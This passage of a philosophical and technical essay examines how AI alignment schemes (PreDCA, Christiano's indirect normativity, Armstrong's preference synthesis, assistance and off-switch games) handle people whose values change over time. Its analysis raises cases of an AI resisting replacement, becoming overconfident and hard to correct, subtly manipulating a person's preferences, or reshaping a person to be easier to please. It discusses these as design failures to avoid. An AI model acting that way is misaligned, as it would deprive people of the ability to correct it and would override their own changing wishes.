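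adopting: ¾ × 8 + ¼ × 128 = 38

not adopting: 12

Adopting scores higher both before and after the adoption, so Pettigrew concludes that the nudge would be legitimate. This is surprising, because he introduced the case to show that the original test was too permissive. On these figures, the man could reject the nudge beforehand only if his present self had more than 29/30 of the weight. Pettigrew could reply that such a different future self may deserve very little weight, but unless that weight is below 1/30, a nudge can still count as legitimate by creating enough enthusiasm.

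In practice, few nudges of this kind would meet Pettigrew's conditions, because the government would need to know how much weight people give to their future selves. If people haven't decided, it would need strong evidence of what they would decide. He thinks it would be wrong to nudge someone into parenthood if they hadn't set their weights but would have set them in favour of staying child-free. He objects because he thinks governments shouldn't have the power to shape citizens' aims, just as they shouldn't put party propaganda in schools. He doesn't base this objection on a loss of autonomy, since accounts like Dworkin's require only that people endorse their aims on reflection, and the new parent does.

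### Approval under ideal conditions

As Pettigrew interprets it, the "as judged by themselves" test already involves some idealisation, because it depends on what people would say if they had all the evidence, unlimited time to think and no irrational biases. But we have to decide what counts as irrational. One of his examples is a worker who pays £140 a month into a pension and won't raise this to £200, because he cares little about his retired self. An ideal version of him would welcome a nudge to pay more if such neglect is irrational, but might still refuse if it isn't. Pettigrew would nearly always use the worker's own view of what is rational.

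Philosophers have also used ideal conditions to define what is good for a person. Henry Sidgwick, in *The Methods of Ethics*, considered the view that someone's good is what they would now want if they could foresee and vividly imagine the consequences of every option. Peter Railton, in *Moral Realism* (1986), asks what a fully informed and rational version of a person would want the actual person to want. His example is Lonnie, a traveler who feels unwell and craves milk, not knowing that he is dehydrated and milk would make him feel worse. A better-informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids.

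In Railton's version, the ideal self acts as an adviser. For example, a fully informed traveller does not need a guidebook but would want their uninformed self to carry one. Aneri's adviser would know what it is like to have each career and could tell her which to want, apparently without favouring her present or future self.

David Sobel (1994) and Connie Rosati (1995) doubt that anyone could be such an adviser. To know what different lives are like, the adviser would have to live them or something very similar, and some experiences exclude others. Sobel's example is growing up Amish without knowing what else society offers, which an adviser who had already lived several other lives couldn't experience. The adviser could lose their memory before each life and regain all the memories at the end, but it isn't clear that anyone would stay sane or be able to compare the lives fairly. Rosati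 adds that what people make of an experience depends on their character. An adviser with Aneri's character may be unable to appreciate some of the lives, and one with a different character may not speak for her.

The order of the experiences can matter as well. Suppose a woman is choosing between a contemplative life and a career as a trader, and her adviser has to spend some years in a monastery and some on a trading floor. If the monastery comes first, the adviser stops caring about money and can see trading only as noise. If trading comes first, the adviser gets used to the excitement and finds the monastery merely dull. With invented figures:

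| Order of experiences | Contemplative life | Life as a trader |
|---|---|---|
| Monastery, then trading floor | 9 | 2 |
| Trading floor, then monastery | 3 | 8 |

Both advisers have lived in both places, but they give opposite advice. One could object that neither is fully informed, because each failed to appreciate the second experience. But if having either experience prevents a person from appreciating the other, nobody could be fully informed. Averaging the rows gives 6 for the contemplative life and 5 for trading, but this requires a shared scale and a reason to weight the advisers equally, as in Pettigrew's theory.

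The number of possible advisers also grows quickly with the number of experiences. Two experiences can come in two orders, but ten can come in 10! = 3,628,800. Many of these orders would presumably lead to the same advice, since most experiences don't spoil one another. Even so, Horne (2022) argues in *Too many cooks* that idealising produces too many ideal selves to give people determinate guidance.

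### Extrapolating what people want

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes a similar standard, for humanity as a whole, to decide what a superintelligent AI should aim at. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, unaware that the diamond is in box B. In one sense Fred wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls this Fred's "volition". Humanity's coherent extrapolated volition is what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were "more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. It counts their wishes where these agree and are reasonably predictable.

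The clause about the people we wish we were adds higher-order preferences. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred decides to kill Steve and says he wants to protect others, but his real motive is hatred. Fred believes hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If he hated Steve less, he would be horrified by the plan. Yudkowsky therefore doesn't count the killing as part of Fred's volition.

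He describes three problems that can arise in working out a volition:

- **Muddle** is inconsistency. For example, someone would not want a banana if they got one, but would complain if they didn't. Bykvist's person who will prefer being single if married, and married if single, has the same problem.
- **Spread** is unpredictability, as when an extrapolation could end with either the monastery or the trading floor.
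- **Distance** is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now.

Yudkowsky wants an AI to be more cautious as these problems get worse, especially about making things happen. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that our distant future selves will attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. He thinks this is probably a good reason to stop people destroying cheesecakes, but may not be a good reason to fill our lives with them. He also thinks the AI should not guess at humanity's wishes if they are too chaotic to extrapolate. He is even stricter about how people treat each other, and thinks we shouldn't usually extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond what the friend would readily agree to.

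These precautions are sensible, but they don't determine which extrapolation is right. Yudkowsky answers that volition should be "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated", but Carlsmith's essay shows why this is difficult. People may be as torn about how to idealise themselves as they are about anything else. If we follow their actual wishes about the method, those wishes might be mistaken and nothing could correct them. To follow their idealised wishes instead, we would already need a method of idealising.

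People's approval of a method after going through it can't show that the method is good, because the method itself may produce the approval. Carlsmith points out that someone could brainwash you into caring only about paperclips and also make you see the brainwashing as enlightenment. His more realistic example is a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who learns that it would convert her too might call it brainwashing now, but she would call it insight after reading it. Full information seems to require reading the novel, but this doesn't settle whether the change is brainwashing or insight.

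Carlsmith also thinks that a fully informed version of a person would need a vast mind, and so would be nothing like a wise friend. He imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. "Galaxy Joe" wants to fill the world with tiny mirrored machines that bounce light in complex patterns, and can't explain why to the present Joe, who would rather have a world of happy puppies. It is hard to see why Joe should defer to this being just because it developed from him.

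Even the usual requirement that a person reflect calmly is based on a preference about how to decide. Franklin and colleagues note that some people feel their true preferences emerge when they are emotional. Judging these people's wishes only by what they would want when calm would impose someone else's ideal on them.

The different methods may agree about much. Hardly any plausible ideal version of Carlsmith would devote himself to eating bricks, so he can call doing so a mistake. Where the ideal selves disagree, he thinks people have to take responsibility for choosing, and so partly create their values instead of discovering them. Ideal conditions could correct a false belief about police work that would otherwise lead Aneri to join. But if the remaining conflict is between liking and disliking conformity, her ideal selves may be as divided as her actual ones.

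### How the change comes about

We could instead ask whether a change happened in an acceptable way. Nora Ammann argues in *The Value Change Problem (sequence)* (2023) that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. For her, legitimacy depends on how the change happens, not on whether the new values are good.

Ammann compares people who all come to love jazz. Daniel suspects that jazz has a value he hasn't yet appreciated, so he spends weeks listening to it and going to concerts. He resembles Callard's aspirants. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Ammann thinks the difference is self-determination. Daniel directs the change and can slow, stop or redirect it, whereas the cult deliberately weakens Elsa's ability to do so.

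This matches most people's reactions to the two cases, but Ammann accepts that it isn't a complete account. Her example of Finley is less clear. A recommendation algorithm keeps showing Finley videos about jazz, and within weeks Finley is obsessed. Finley didn't set out to change, and the company designed the algorithm largely to make money, but nobody coerced Finley as the cult coerced Elsa. Ammann also wants to test her account on parenting and education, where adults shape children's values long before the children can direct the process.

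Ammann's standard also excludes some changes that would be good. If pressing a button would make everyone peaceful, her standard would forbid pressing it unless the button worked through a process that was legitimate for everyone involved. Ammann accepts this because she thinks abandoning legitimacy would risk much worse results. But her standard also fits badly with some ordinary changes that people can't control once they have begun. A new parent can't easily slow, stop or redirect what is happening to them, and few people would call the resulting love for their child illegitimate.

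Ammann thinks preventing change can also be wrong. She borrows the idea of "value collapse" from the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen. When a school measures success by average grades, students and teachers pay more attention to what the grades capture and less to things like curiosity or wisdom. They may then stop noticing what the grades leave out, and lose the chance to come to value it. An AI assistant that suggested hobbies based only on someone's existing values could narrow their life in a similar way.

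Franklin and colleagues make a related distinction between permissible preference change and manipulation. They argue that people have "preference-change preferences", meaning preferences about how their preferences form. Following the philosopher Ben Colburn, they object to subliminal methods because these leave people unable to understand why they have their new preferences. They also reject deliberately induced addiction, but accept learning and deliberate efforts to shape one's own character. They take from Sunstein the idea that influence is manipulative if it doesn't engage people's capacity for reflective choice.

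Being able to resist or reverse the process that changes our preferences probably matters more than being aware of it, which supports Ammann's emphasis on control. Most of us picked up our manners and tastes in food from our families without noticing, and few people would call this manipulation. A smoker may know exactly how nicotine produces the craving and still struggle to resist it.

Aneri would have a good deal of control. She knows roughly how police work would change her, nobody is forcing her to join, and she could resign. But much of the change would come from daily habit and the company of other officers, with little reflection on her part. As she came to value conformity more, she would be less inclined to resign. Even if we count the change as legitimate, that only makes joining the police acceptable. Taking the conservation job and staying as she is would also be acceptable,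 so she would still have to choose.

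## Which moment do formal definitions of a person's utility function choose?

Aneri can put off deciding how much her later values should count, but a designer who wants an AI system to maximise Aneri's utility function has to define it before the system starts. Any definition contains a time index, even if the designer never thinks about it. Yudkowsky described coherent extrapolated volition in words, but other researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people want, have tried to define a person's utility function mathematically.

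One invented case will help to compare their definitions. Ingrid is thirty, has no children and doesn't want any. She is saving up to sail round the world. She sets up an AI system that reads her utility function and will manage her affairs from then on. At thirty-three she has a son, and a year later she would rather spend the money on working less and being at home with him. Assuming a shared scale:

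| | Voyage | Staying at home with her son |
|---|---|---|
| Ingrid at thirty | 6 | 4 |
| Ingrid at thirty-four | 2 | 9 |

The younger Ingrid has always thought that parents should look after their children. A good reading of her values would include this, so the system would never let the boy go hungry. But it would leave him with loving grandparents for two years while she sailed, which the older Ingrid, as his mother, couldn't bear.

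### Reading a program that existed before the machine

In 2022 Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of intelligent agents, proposed a protocol called PreDCA, short for precursor detection, classification and assistance. It relies on infra-Bayesian physicalism. According to *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, this theory formalises the view that something exists if a particular computation takes place somewhere in the universe. To find out whether a program is running, we ask whether the world would look different if its output were different. For example, if a computer is testing whether a number is prime, a different answer would change what appears on the screen. The theory treats people as programs too, so an AI could use it to look for agents around it.

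The AI first looks for its precursors, the agents that could have prevented it from existing by acting differently. Ingrid is a precursor because she could have decided not to set up the system, and so is her great-grandmother, who could have decided not to have children. Kosoy recognises that this test might pick out anyone who ever lived, and suggests choosing the nearest precursor as the user. Roughly, this is the one who first exchanges information with the AI after it starts.

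The AI then infers what the user wants, by measuring how well the user's policy serves each possible utility function U:

g(U) = −log₂ Pr[a random policy does at least as well by U as the user's own policy]

If only one random policy in 1,024 would do as well as Ingrid's at getting her round the world, this goal has a g of 10. Simple goals get priority, so the probability that U is her utility function is proportional to

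2^(g(U) − K(U))

where K(U) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that computes U. Suppose that "sail round the world" takes 5 bits, so the exponent is 10 − 5 = 5. If "get rich" has a g of 6 and takes 4 bits, its exponent is 2. Sailing is then 2³ = 8 times as likely to be her goal. (Real utility functions would be far longer.)

The penalty for length is meant to exclude goals like "do exactly what Ingrid does", which fit her behaviour perfectly but provide no useful information about what she wants. As *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) explains, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann have used such goals to argue that behaviour alone can't reveal a person's utility function. Kosoy disagrees, but the penalty may be too small. If a random policy is a random string of choices and Ingrid makes a million yes-or-no choices in her life, "do exactly what Ingrid does" has a g of a million.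 If a description of her brain takes fewer bits than that, the definition could select this goal.

Kosoy says that if the AI modified people, only the unmodified people would count as precursors. The AI therefore can't change whose values it serves. But the same rule excludes Ingrid at thirty-four, even if the AI had nothing to do with her having a son, because nothing she does at that age can prevent a system from having started four years earlier.

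Ingrid's later values might still affect the utility function indirectly. The AI examines her program, which determines what she would do in any situation, including if she had a son. The utility function might therefore depend on how she would act in that situation, though what she actually does later can't alter it. Suppose the goal "sail, unless you have a child to care for" takes 9 bits and has a g of 18, because it fits her behaviour both with and without a child. Its exponent is 9, so it is 16 times as likely as plain "sail", and the system would cancel the voyage. If the exception were harder to describe and the goal took 14 bits, its exponent would be 4 and plain "sail" would be more likely.

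This would explain motherhood the way Stigler and Becker explain a growing love of music, without any change in underlying preferences. However, it doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones. If Ingrid would crave heroin after a few injections, her program determines that too, and the best-fitting function might assign value to heroin for an addicted Ingrid.

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* renames the protocol Physicalist Superimitation and says its purpose is to "reliably learn and act on the user's values". In 2025, *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* removed what it calls the theory's biggest limitation, a requirement that, roughly, stopped an agent from preferring that a computation not take place. People have many such preferences, for example that nobody should suffer. The theory can now represent more of what Ingrid wants, but this change doesn't determine the moment at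 which to read her preferences.

### Letting a copy of the person think it over

Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* suggests a different kind of definition:

U(w) = how good I would judge world w to be after an idealised process of reflection

In this line, "I" means the person at the time of writing. If Ingrid wrote it at thirty and again at thirty-four, she would define two different functions unless reflection led both selves to the same view.

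Christiano (2012) made this kind of definition precise in *A formalization of indirect normativity*. "Indirect normativity" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for giving a machine a way to find its goal instead of the goal itself. Christiano presented his definition as the first precisely specified goal that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible results, but he did not think it adequately solved the problem of controlling AI.

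*Formalizing Value Extrapolation*, a summary of the proposal with a long discussion by readers, explains the steps fairly clearly. Researchers record data about a person's brain and define H as a model that fits the data. They define T as an idealised computer with unlimited power. H can use T with no time limit, for example to simulate the outside world and what the AI does there, and finally outputs a number. The AI acts to make this number as large as possible. It doesn't have to run the whole process, because it can reason about the likely result, just as we can conclude that the person would almost certainly disapprove of torture.

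The AI can't corrupt a scan taken before it starts, but the scan only determines who starts deliberating. The emulated Ingrid could think for a million years, and her values might change as she did, which could corrupt the result. One reader compared her to someone locked in a box until they answer a moral question, who might become resentful and give the wrong answer out of spite. The reply, apparently from Christiano, was that she could first build herself a pleasant environment and some company. He also accepted that her values might change in other ways, for instance that she might come to care more about hypothetical people after realising that she was hypothetical. Other readers worried that small early decisions could greatly affect the outcome, or that she would procrastinate forever among simulated pleasures.

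Another reader asked what happens when people later modify themselves. The reply was that H only starts the process, and can go on to simulate the kinds of minds that people turn into. The reader objected that the AI would mostly reason about these simulations without running them, so the definition would become increasingly outdated. That doesn't follow, because estimating the result of a definition doesn't change the definition. But the emulated Ingrid still decides whether the mother's view counts. She could simulate herself as a mother and be won over, or conclude that motherhood had clouded her judgment. A different reader pointed out that a selfish emulation might direct the AI to benefit itself and neglect the living person.

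The living Ingrid can also affect what the AI believes about the definition. One suggestion in the discussion was that an AI unable to work out H's views from brain data could ask people. But if it asks Ingrid at thirty-four, she will answer as a mother, and her opinion may be a poor guide to what someone scanned at thirty would conclude.

Christiano later helped develop a version that refers to people more like those who actually exist. It appears in a report on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting an AI to reveal what it knows. In this version, a person today chooses a delegate, such as a future self living in good conditions. That delegate chooses the next one, and so on, until the delegates understand enough to judge the distant future. *How is ARC planning to use ELK*, about the Alignment Research Center's plans, adds that people should decide when and how AI takes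 part in moral deliberation, without being forced by competitive pressure.

This is a kind of endorsed trajectory, because each delegate has to be acceptable to the one before. If Ingrid trusts herself to judge well after having a child, her later self can become a delegate. If she thinks mothers lose their judgment, she will choose someone else. As with Ullmann-Margalit's advice to change gradually, every step might be acceptable even though the last delegate holds views the first would have rejected.

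*New Metaethical AI Summary and Q and A at UC Berkeley* similarly defines a brain's "rational utility function" as the one its decision algorithm would reach by making better decisions about what to value while avoiding "unrelated distortions of value". A reader asked how anyone could measure such a distortion. The answer matters in Ingrid's case, because the definition excludes her love for her son if that love is a distortion, but includes it if it comes from a better decision about what to value.

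### Assembling preferences around one moment

Armstrong's 2019 research agenda is the most explicit about time. He aims to construct a utility function, U_H^t, that adequately combines the preferences of a human H at or around time t. Because he thinks behaviour can't determine preferences, he looks for them in people's mental models. His basic unit is a partial preference, which compares situations that differ in one respect, such as being rich or poor. People have only a few of these in mind at any moment, so Armstrong adds the ones that brief hypothetical questions would bring out. The questions have to be brief because a long conversation could create new preferences.

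Each preference has a weight. The method extends partial preferences to cover all possible situations, puts them on a common scale and adds them up. Suppose Ingrid gives adventure a weight of 0.6 and closeness to family 0.4. The voyage scores 10 for adventure and 0 for closeness, and staying at home is the reverse:

voyage: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

home: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4

Higher-order preferences can then change the weights. If Ingrid wishes she were less self-absorbed, that wish might lower the weight on adventure to 0.45 and raise the weight on closeness to 0.55. Home would win by 5.5 to 4.5. Armstrong doesn't let higher-order preferences automatically override others, so a vague wish needn't outweigh a strong love. The method also corrects for factual mistakes. If Ingrid wanted no children only because she believed parents can never travel, the function would include her wish to travel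 but not her aversion to children.

All of these preferences and weights come from around time t, so a wish to be less self-absorbed counts if Ingrid has it at thirty, but not if she first develops it at thirty-four. Armstrong considers averaging the function over a period. A short period would give too much influence to passing urges, while a long one would leave more room for manipulation and drift. A one-month average would leave out Ingrid's preferences as a mother. A ten-year average would include them, but by then the system would have been managing her life for much of that time.

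Armstrong expects people's preferences to become stable soon, and would rather build a stable combination now than let them drift into one. Long-running panel studies show no sign that ordinary adults' values will soon stop changing, so he is presumably thinking of people who can use technology to modify themselves. But he recognises that many people see moral growth as part of who they are. A fixed function can allow for some of this growth. For example, someone who wants whatever makes humanity flourish could become an anarchist on learning that anarchism does. Deeper changes would be harder to allow for. Armstrong thinks that making someone gradually less selfish on a schedule would be a cheat, because the end point would already be known. He suggests letting values change within set areas, but leaves open how to do this.

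Armstrong also expects people to object when a machine tells them what they really want. Ingrid at thirty-four would certainly object to the voyage, and the system might mistake her new values for resentment at having a conclusion imposed on her. He suggests involving people in building the function so that they will accept it more readily. More controversially, he suggests that if the function is fairly safe, we might want the AI to "subtly manipulate" people's preferences towards it. In Ingrid's case, the system would be trying to make a devoted mother want to go sailing again. One reader objected that people who found out about the manipulation would trust the AI less.

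| | Evidence | Time index | Effect of later change | The author on change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kosoy's PreDCA | The user's program, including what it would do in other situations | Before the AI starts | None from actual change, but predicted behaviour may matter | People whom the AI has modified don't count. The original outline doesn't discuss other changes. |
| Christiano's 2012 definition | Data about the person's brain | When researchers record the data | Only what the emulated person chooses to take into account | Deliberation may change values, and the emulation can simulate modified minds. |
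| Armstrong's synthesis | Partial and higher-order preferences | At or around time t | None, unless the function averages over a longer period or already values change | Moral growth matters to many people, and the method still needs a way to include it. |

### Can the function defer to later selves?

If Ingrid's wishes before the AI acts define its goal, the AI can't get itself an easier goal by persuading her to want something else. But she also can't correct the goal if the birth of her son changes what she wants. The AI is in much the same position as the Russian nobleman's wife, who had to refuse if he ever asked to keep his land. The nobleman had asked his wife to refuse, though, whereas Ingrid may never have considered whether the AI should disregard her later wishes.

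The obvious remedy is a utility function that already gives weight to what she will want later. For a whole life L, it could be

U(L) = (1 − λ) × u₃₀(L) + λ × u₃₄(L)

where λ is the weight that Ingrid gives at thirty to her later self. This is Pettigrew's weighted average, except that she can't change the weights as she gets older. The voyage scores 6 − 4λ and staying at home scores 4 + 5λ, so the system should cancel the voyage if λ is more than 2/9. Kosoy mentions a related weakness of PreDCA: once the AI is confident that it has identified its user, it will defer to the user only as far as the utility function requires. If λ is 0, the mother can protest as much as she likes.

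Under Kosoy's definition, the evidence for whether λ is above 0 would come from Ingrid's policy. If she avoids decisions that a future self couldn't reverse, for example, that would be evidence that it is. Someone like Fernando, who signs a binding pension form because he expects to change his mind, would provide evidence that it isn't. The emulated person in Christiano's definition has more freedom, because she could reward the AI for replacing itself with a system that obeys the living Ingrid.

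Armstrong could ask her at thirty whether the system should follow her new wishes if she ever has a child and comes to love it. She might well say yes, but his rules could discount this answer. They give less weight to preferences about extreme or unfamiliar situations, and a preference of the form "if this happens to me, I want to value that" counts only if a short stream of information could meet the condition. Without that limit, a long course of persuasion could count as permission to change someone's values. Becoming a devoted parent takes months or years, so the limit might exclude it too.

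Even if the function defers, it has to specify which later selves count. Suppose the AI could make Ingrid delighted with everything, like the person who takes Bricker's pill. At thirty she would rate this life at −20, but after the change she would rate it at 100. With λ at 0.5, this life scores −10 + 50 = 40, while staying at home with her son scores 6.5. A weight that protects the mother's wishes therefore also gives the AI a reason to turn Ingrid into a different woman who is easier to please.

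Ingrid could restrict the clause to changes that she approves of at thirty. This would exclude the drugged life, but perhaps motherhood too, since at thirty she doesn't want children and may dread becoming someone who lives for them. If her later self did the approving instead, the drugged life would qualify, because the drugged woman is delighted with it. Ammann's test of whether the person directed the change would handle the drug better, but it fits parenthood badly. A deferring clause therefore also needs a separate rule about which changes count. If that rule also comes from the reading at thirty, it can't use anything Ingrid learns later about which changes were good for her.

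Ingrid could also replace the system. If she started a new one at thirty-four, she would be one of its precursors, and it would presumably read the values she has as a mother. But the old system would have to let her replace it, and it has some reason not to, because it is working towards the voyage. It might also already have influenced the values that the new system would read. Kosoy's protocol rejects hypotheses in which an AI has suspicious precursors, but it makes an exception for earlier AIs. It therefore protects Ingrid's values from the new system, but not from the old one, which has been managing her life for four years.

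## What happens in an assistance game when the reward parameter changes?

A system that reads Ingrid's values once, when she is thirty, can't learn from anything she does later. The alternative is a machine that keeps watching her and revises its view of what she wants. The standard model of such a machine is the assistance game, which Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define as a game between a person and a robot. It has these parts:

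- S, the possible states of the world. For Ingrid, a state might include her savings and whether she owns a boat.
- A^H and A^R, the actions open to the person and to the robot.
- T(s′ | s, a^H, a^R), the probability that the world moves from state s to state s′ when they take those actions.
- Θ, the possible values of the reward parameter θ, which fixes what the person wants.
- R(s, a^H, a^R; θ), the reward, which is the same for both players.
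- P₀(s₀, θ), the probability of each combination of starting state and θ.
- γ, a number from 0 to 1 that determines how much less a reward counts the later it comes.

The game begins with a random draw of a starting state and a reward parameter θ. Only the person sees θ. At each step, both the person and the robot see the state, choose an action and see what the other did. The robot scores well only if the person does, so it has a reason to learn θ, and the person has a reason to teach it to the robot. Learning the person's desires in this way is different from copying them. A robot that works out that its owner wants coffee in the morning should make coffee for the owner rather than come to want coffee itself.

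In one of the paper's examples, a person makes two office supplies, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. If θ is 0.52, someone working alone would make two paperclips. But a robot that saw this might conclude that she strongly prefers paperclips and make 90 more, for a total value of 92 × 0.52 = 47.84. If she makes one of each, and the robot concludes that she has only a slight preference, it makes 50 of each and the total value is 51. Her own two items are worth 0.04 less this way, but they give the robot a better idea of her preference.

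The definition describes θ as "static", and the results depend on this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the players can do as well as possible even if the robot remembers nothing about the past beyond its current belief about θ. When θ is static, an old action is as good a guide to it as a recent one. But if θ is 0.9 when the person makes two paperclips and falls to 0.1 before the robot starts work, the robot makes 90 paperclips, now worth 9 in total, when it could have made staples worth 81.

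### Why uncertainty makes the robot defer

AI safety researchers value the assistance game partly because it gives a machine a reason to accept correction. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) describes a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide whether to switch it off.

Suppose the robot is thinking of buying Ingrid a boat. It believes there is a 60 per cent chance that the purchase is worth 10 to her and a 40 per cent chance that it is worth −10. Switching off is worth 0. If she always decides correctly, the options compare as follows:

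buy now: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2

ask first: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The robot gains 4 by asking, because she will stop it when the purchase would be bad. In general, if U is the value of the action to the person, the gain over the robot's next best option is

min{ E[U | U > 0] × Pr(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] × Pr(U < 0) }

which here is the smaller of 6 and 4. The gain shrinks as the robot becomes more confident. At 99 per cent, asking is worth 9.9 and buying at once is worth 9.8. When the robot is certain, it gains nothing by asking.

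Real people also make mistakes. If Ingrid gives the wrong answer 5 per cent of the time, a robot that is 60 per cent sure should still ask her, because asking is worth 5.5 and going ahead is worth 2. A robot that is 99 per cent sure should go ahead without asking, because asking is worth 9.4 and going ahead is worth 9.8. This is reasonable when the confidence is justified. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a car driving a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. But they also warn that an overconfident machine will be hard to correct, and a change in θ can easily make a machine overconfident.

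### How old evidence becomes misleading

A simple calculation shows how this happens. The robot thinks that Ingrid's θ is either A, which favours the voyage, or B, which favours staying at home. At first it considers them equally likely. It watches how she spends her free evenings, and it knows that she picks the option that matches her θ 80 per cent of the time. (People were about this inconsistent on the least stable pairs in the kidney study.)

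Each evening spent on the voyage multiplies the odds in favour of A by 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, and each evening spent on home life divides them by 4. After 20 evenings, 16 for the voyage and 4 for home, the odds are

4^(16 − 4) = 4^12 = 16,777,216 to 1

Now her θ changes to B, and she chooses home about 80 per cent of the time. In ten evenings, she chooses it about six more times than the voyage. She must choose home 12 more times than the voyage before the robot's odds are even again, which takes about 12 / 0.6 = 20 evenings, as long as it had watched her before the change. If it had watched her for ten years, its odds would take about ten more years to become even.

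In the meantime, the robot has almost no reason to ask her anything. If buying the boat is worth 10 under A and −10 under B, asking gains it about 0.0000006, so even a tiny penalty for interrupting her would outweigh the gain. The robot has followed the rules of probability, and its only mistake is assuming that θ never changes.

We can correct this by letting the robot allow for a 1 per cent chance that θ switches between one choice and the next. If p is its probability for A after one evening, its probability before the next is

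0.99 × p + 0.01 × (1 − p)

Even if p were 1, this would be 0.99, so the odds before a new choice can never exceed 99 to 1. Since 4 to the power of 3.3 is nearly 100, she needs to choose home only about 3.3 more times than the voyage to bring the odds back to even. That takes about 3.3 / 0.6 = 5.5 evenings, or six in practice. The robot also still has a reason to consult her, because at 99 to 1 it gains 0.1 by asking.

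However, the robot will sometimes mistake ordinary noise for change. If Ingrid still wants to sail but spends three consecutive evenings at home, its odds for the voyage fall to roughly even, while a robot that assumed a fixed θ would still have odds of 262,144 to 1. With a 20 per cent chance of a mismatch each evening, the first run of three comes after about 155 evenings on average. If the robot responds by asking her why, it wastes a moment of her time. If it acts without asking, it might cancel her mooring when she had only stayed home because her sister was visiting.

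A smaller chance of change produces fewer false alarms and a slower response:

| Chance of change between choices | Highest possible odds before a choice | Choices needed to return to even odds |
|---|---|---|
| None | No limit | About as many as before the change |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 999,999 to 1 | About 17 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9,999 to 1 | About 11 |
| 1 in 100 | 99 to 1 | About 6 |

Even a one-in-a-million chance of change removes the worst of the problem, because the length of the history no longer matters. But a good robot would vary this figure. The long-running surveys suggest that most adults' values change slowly, so the chance should be tiny on an ordinary day. It should be much higher in the months after Ingrid has a child.

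### People who are still learning what they like

So far Ingrid has known what she wants, and her choices have departed from it only at random. Many people are more like Alice, who had never tried a banana. Their choices change as they discover their tastes, even though the tastes themselves may be stable.

*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) models a robot that helps such a person. A multi-armed bandit is like a row of slot machines, called arms, with different average payouts. In each round, the person suggests an arm, the robot chooses which arm to play, and only the person sees the payout. θ describes the payouts and stays fixed, but the person doesn't know it at the start.

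A robot can easily help someone who already knows the best arm. If she suggests that arm more often than any other, the robot can play her most frequent suggestion, and its expected total loss stays finite however long the game lasts. The same rule can fail permanently if she is still learning. Suppose she knows one arm's average reward, and a second, better arm gives low rewards at first. She goes back to suggesting the familiar arm, the robot settles on it too, and neither learns that the second arm is better. The robot can prevent this by playing every arm from time to time, less and less often, so that she gets a chance to learn.

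Chan and colleagues tested this with simulated people who chose among four arms over 50 rounds. One kind of learner usually chose the arm with the best record and otherwise chose at random. A robot trained to help this kind of learner raised the total reward by 2.13, while a robot that assumed the learner already knew her preferences lowered it by 3.95. That assumption led to worse results than no help for four of the five kinds of learner.

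Better learners weren't always easier to help. Someone who stays with an arm after a win and switches after a loss does badly alone, because she abandons good arms too readily. But the robot can infer from her next suggestion exactly whether she won or lost the last round. With its help, her reward was on average 3.5 below what always playing the best arm would have given, compared with 3.2 below for the best learner playing alone.

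In another version, the robot could play an arm itself or let the person choose. It learned to try the arms for her at first, then watch what she chose, and finally play the arm she seemed to like best. It skipped the first stage if its designers assumed that she knew her preferences from the start.

Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, asked how much an observer can infer from a learner. In their simplest example, one button usually gives an apple and another usually gives a banana. The less reliable the buttons are, the less an observer can infer from an expert's choice, and if each button gives either fruit half the time, the observer can infer nothing. A learner who gets an apple and then presses the same button again still shows that she likes apples, because she is reacting to the result.

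They also simulated people moving around a five-by-five grid with 25 possible reward functions, so a random guess would be right 4 per cent of the time. After watching a learner make 181 attempts, an observer who assumed that she wasn't learning gave the true reward function a probability only slightly above 4 per cent. An observer who mistook an expert for a learner did about as badly. Observers who knew that she was learning but were wrong about some details of how she learned usually did much better, often giving the true function a probability of 20 per cent or more. Learners weren't always more informative than experts, who revealed more when people's actions contained little random noise.

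These experiments are a good argument against treating early choices as settled preferences, but all the people in them were simulated, and their θ never changed. This matters because Ingrid's move from sailing to home life could be a discovery of what she already wanted or a change in θ. If it is a discovery, the robot should perhaps have encouraged her to spend time with children sooner. If it is a change, her evenings with the charts were what she wanted at the time. A robot that "explores" on her behalf also assumes that new experiences only reveal her tastes, whereas having a child would probably change them.

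### Recent models of a changing θ

Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens*, list changes in people's values over time as one of three core challenges for alignment, and describe models that treat a person's values as a hidden state with its own dynamics. The two-state calculation for Ingrid is a very small model of this kind. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026) discusses systems that adapt to a record of past interactions without retraining. After a person's preferences switch, the most successful interactions in that record become examples of what not to do. This problem is worst for systems that learned to imitate whatever earned high rewards before.

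Much of the recent work on assistance games still fixes θ at the start. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) allowed for about 10^400 possible reward parameters, while earlier studies had allowed for around ten or fewer. But the game still draws one parameter at the beginning and keeps it.

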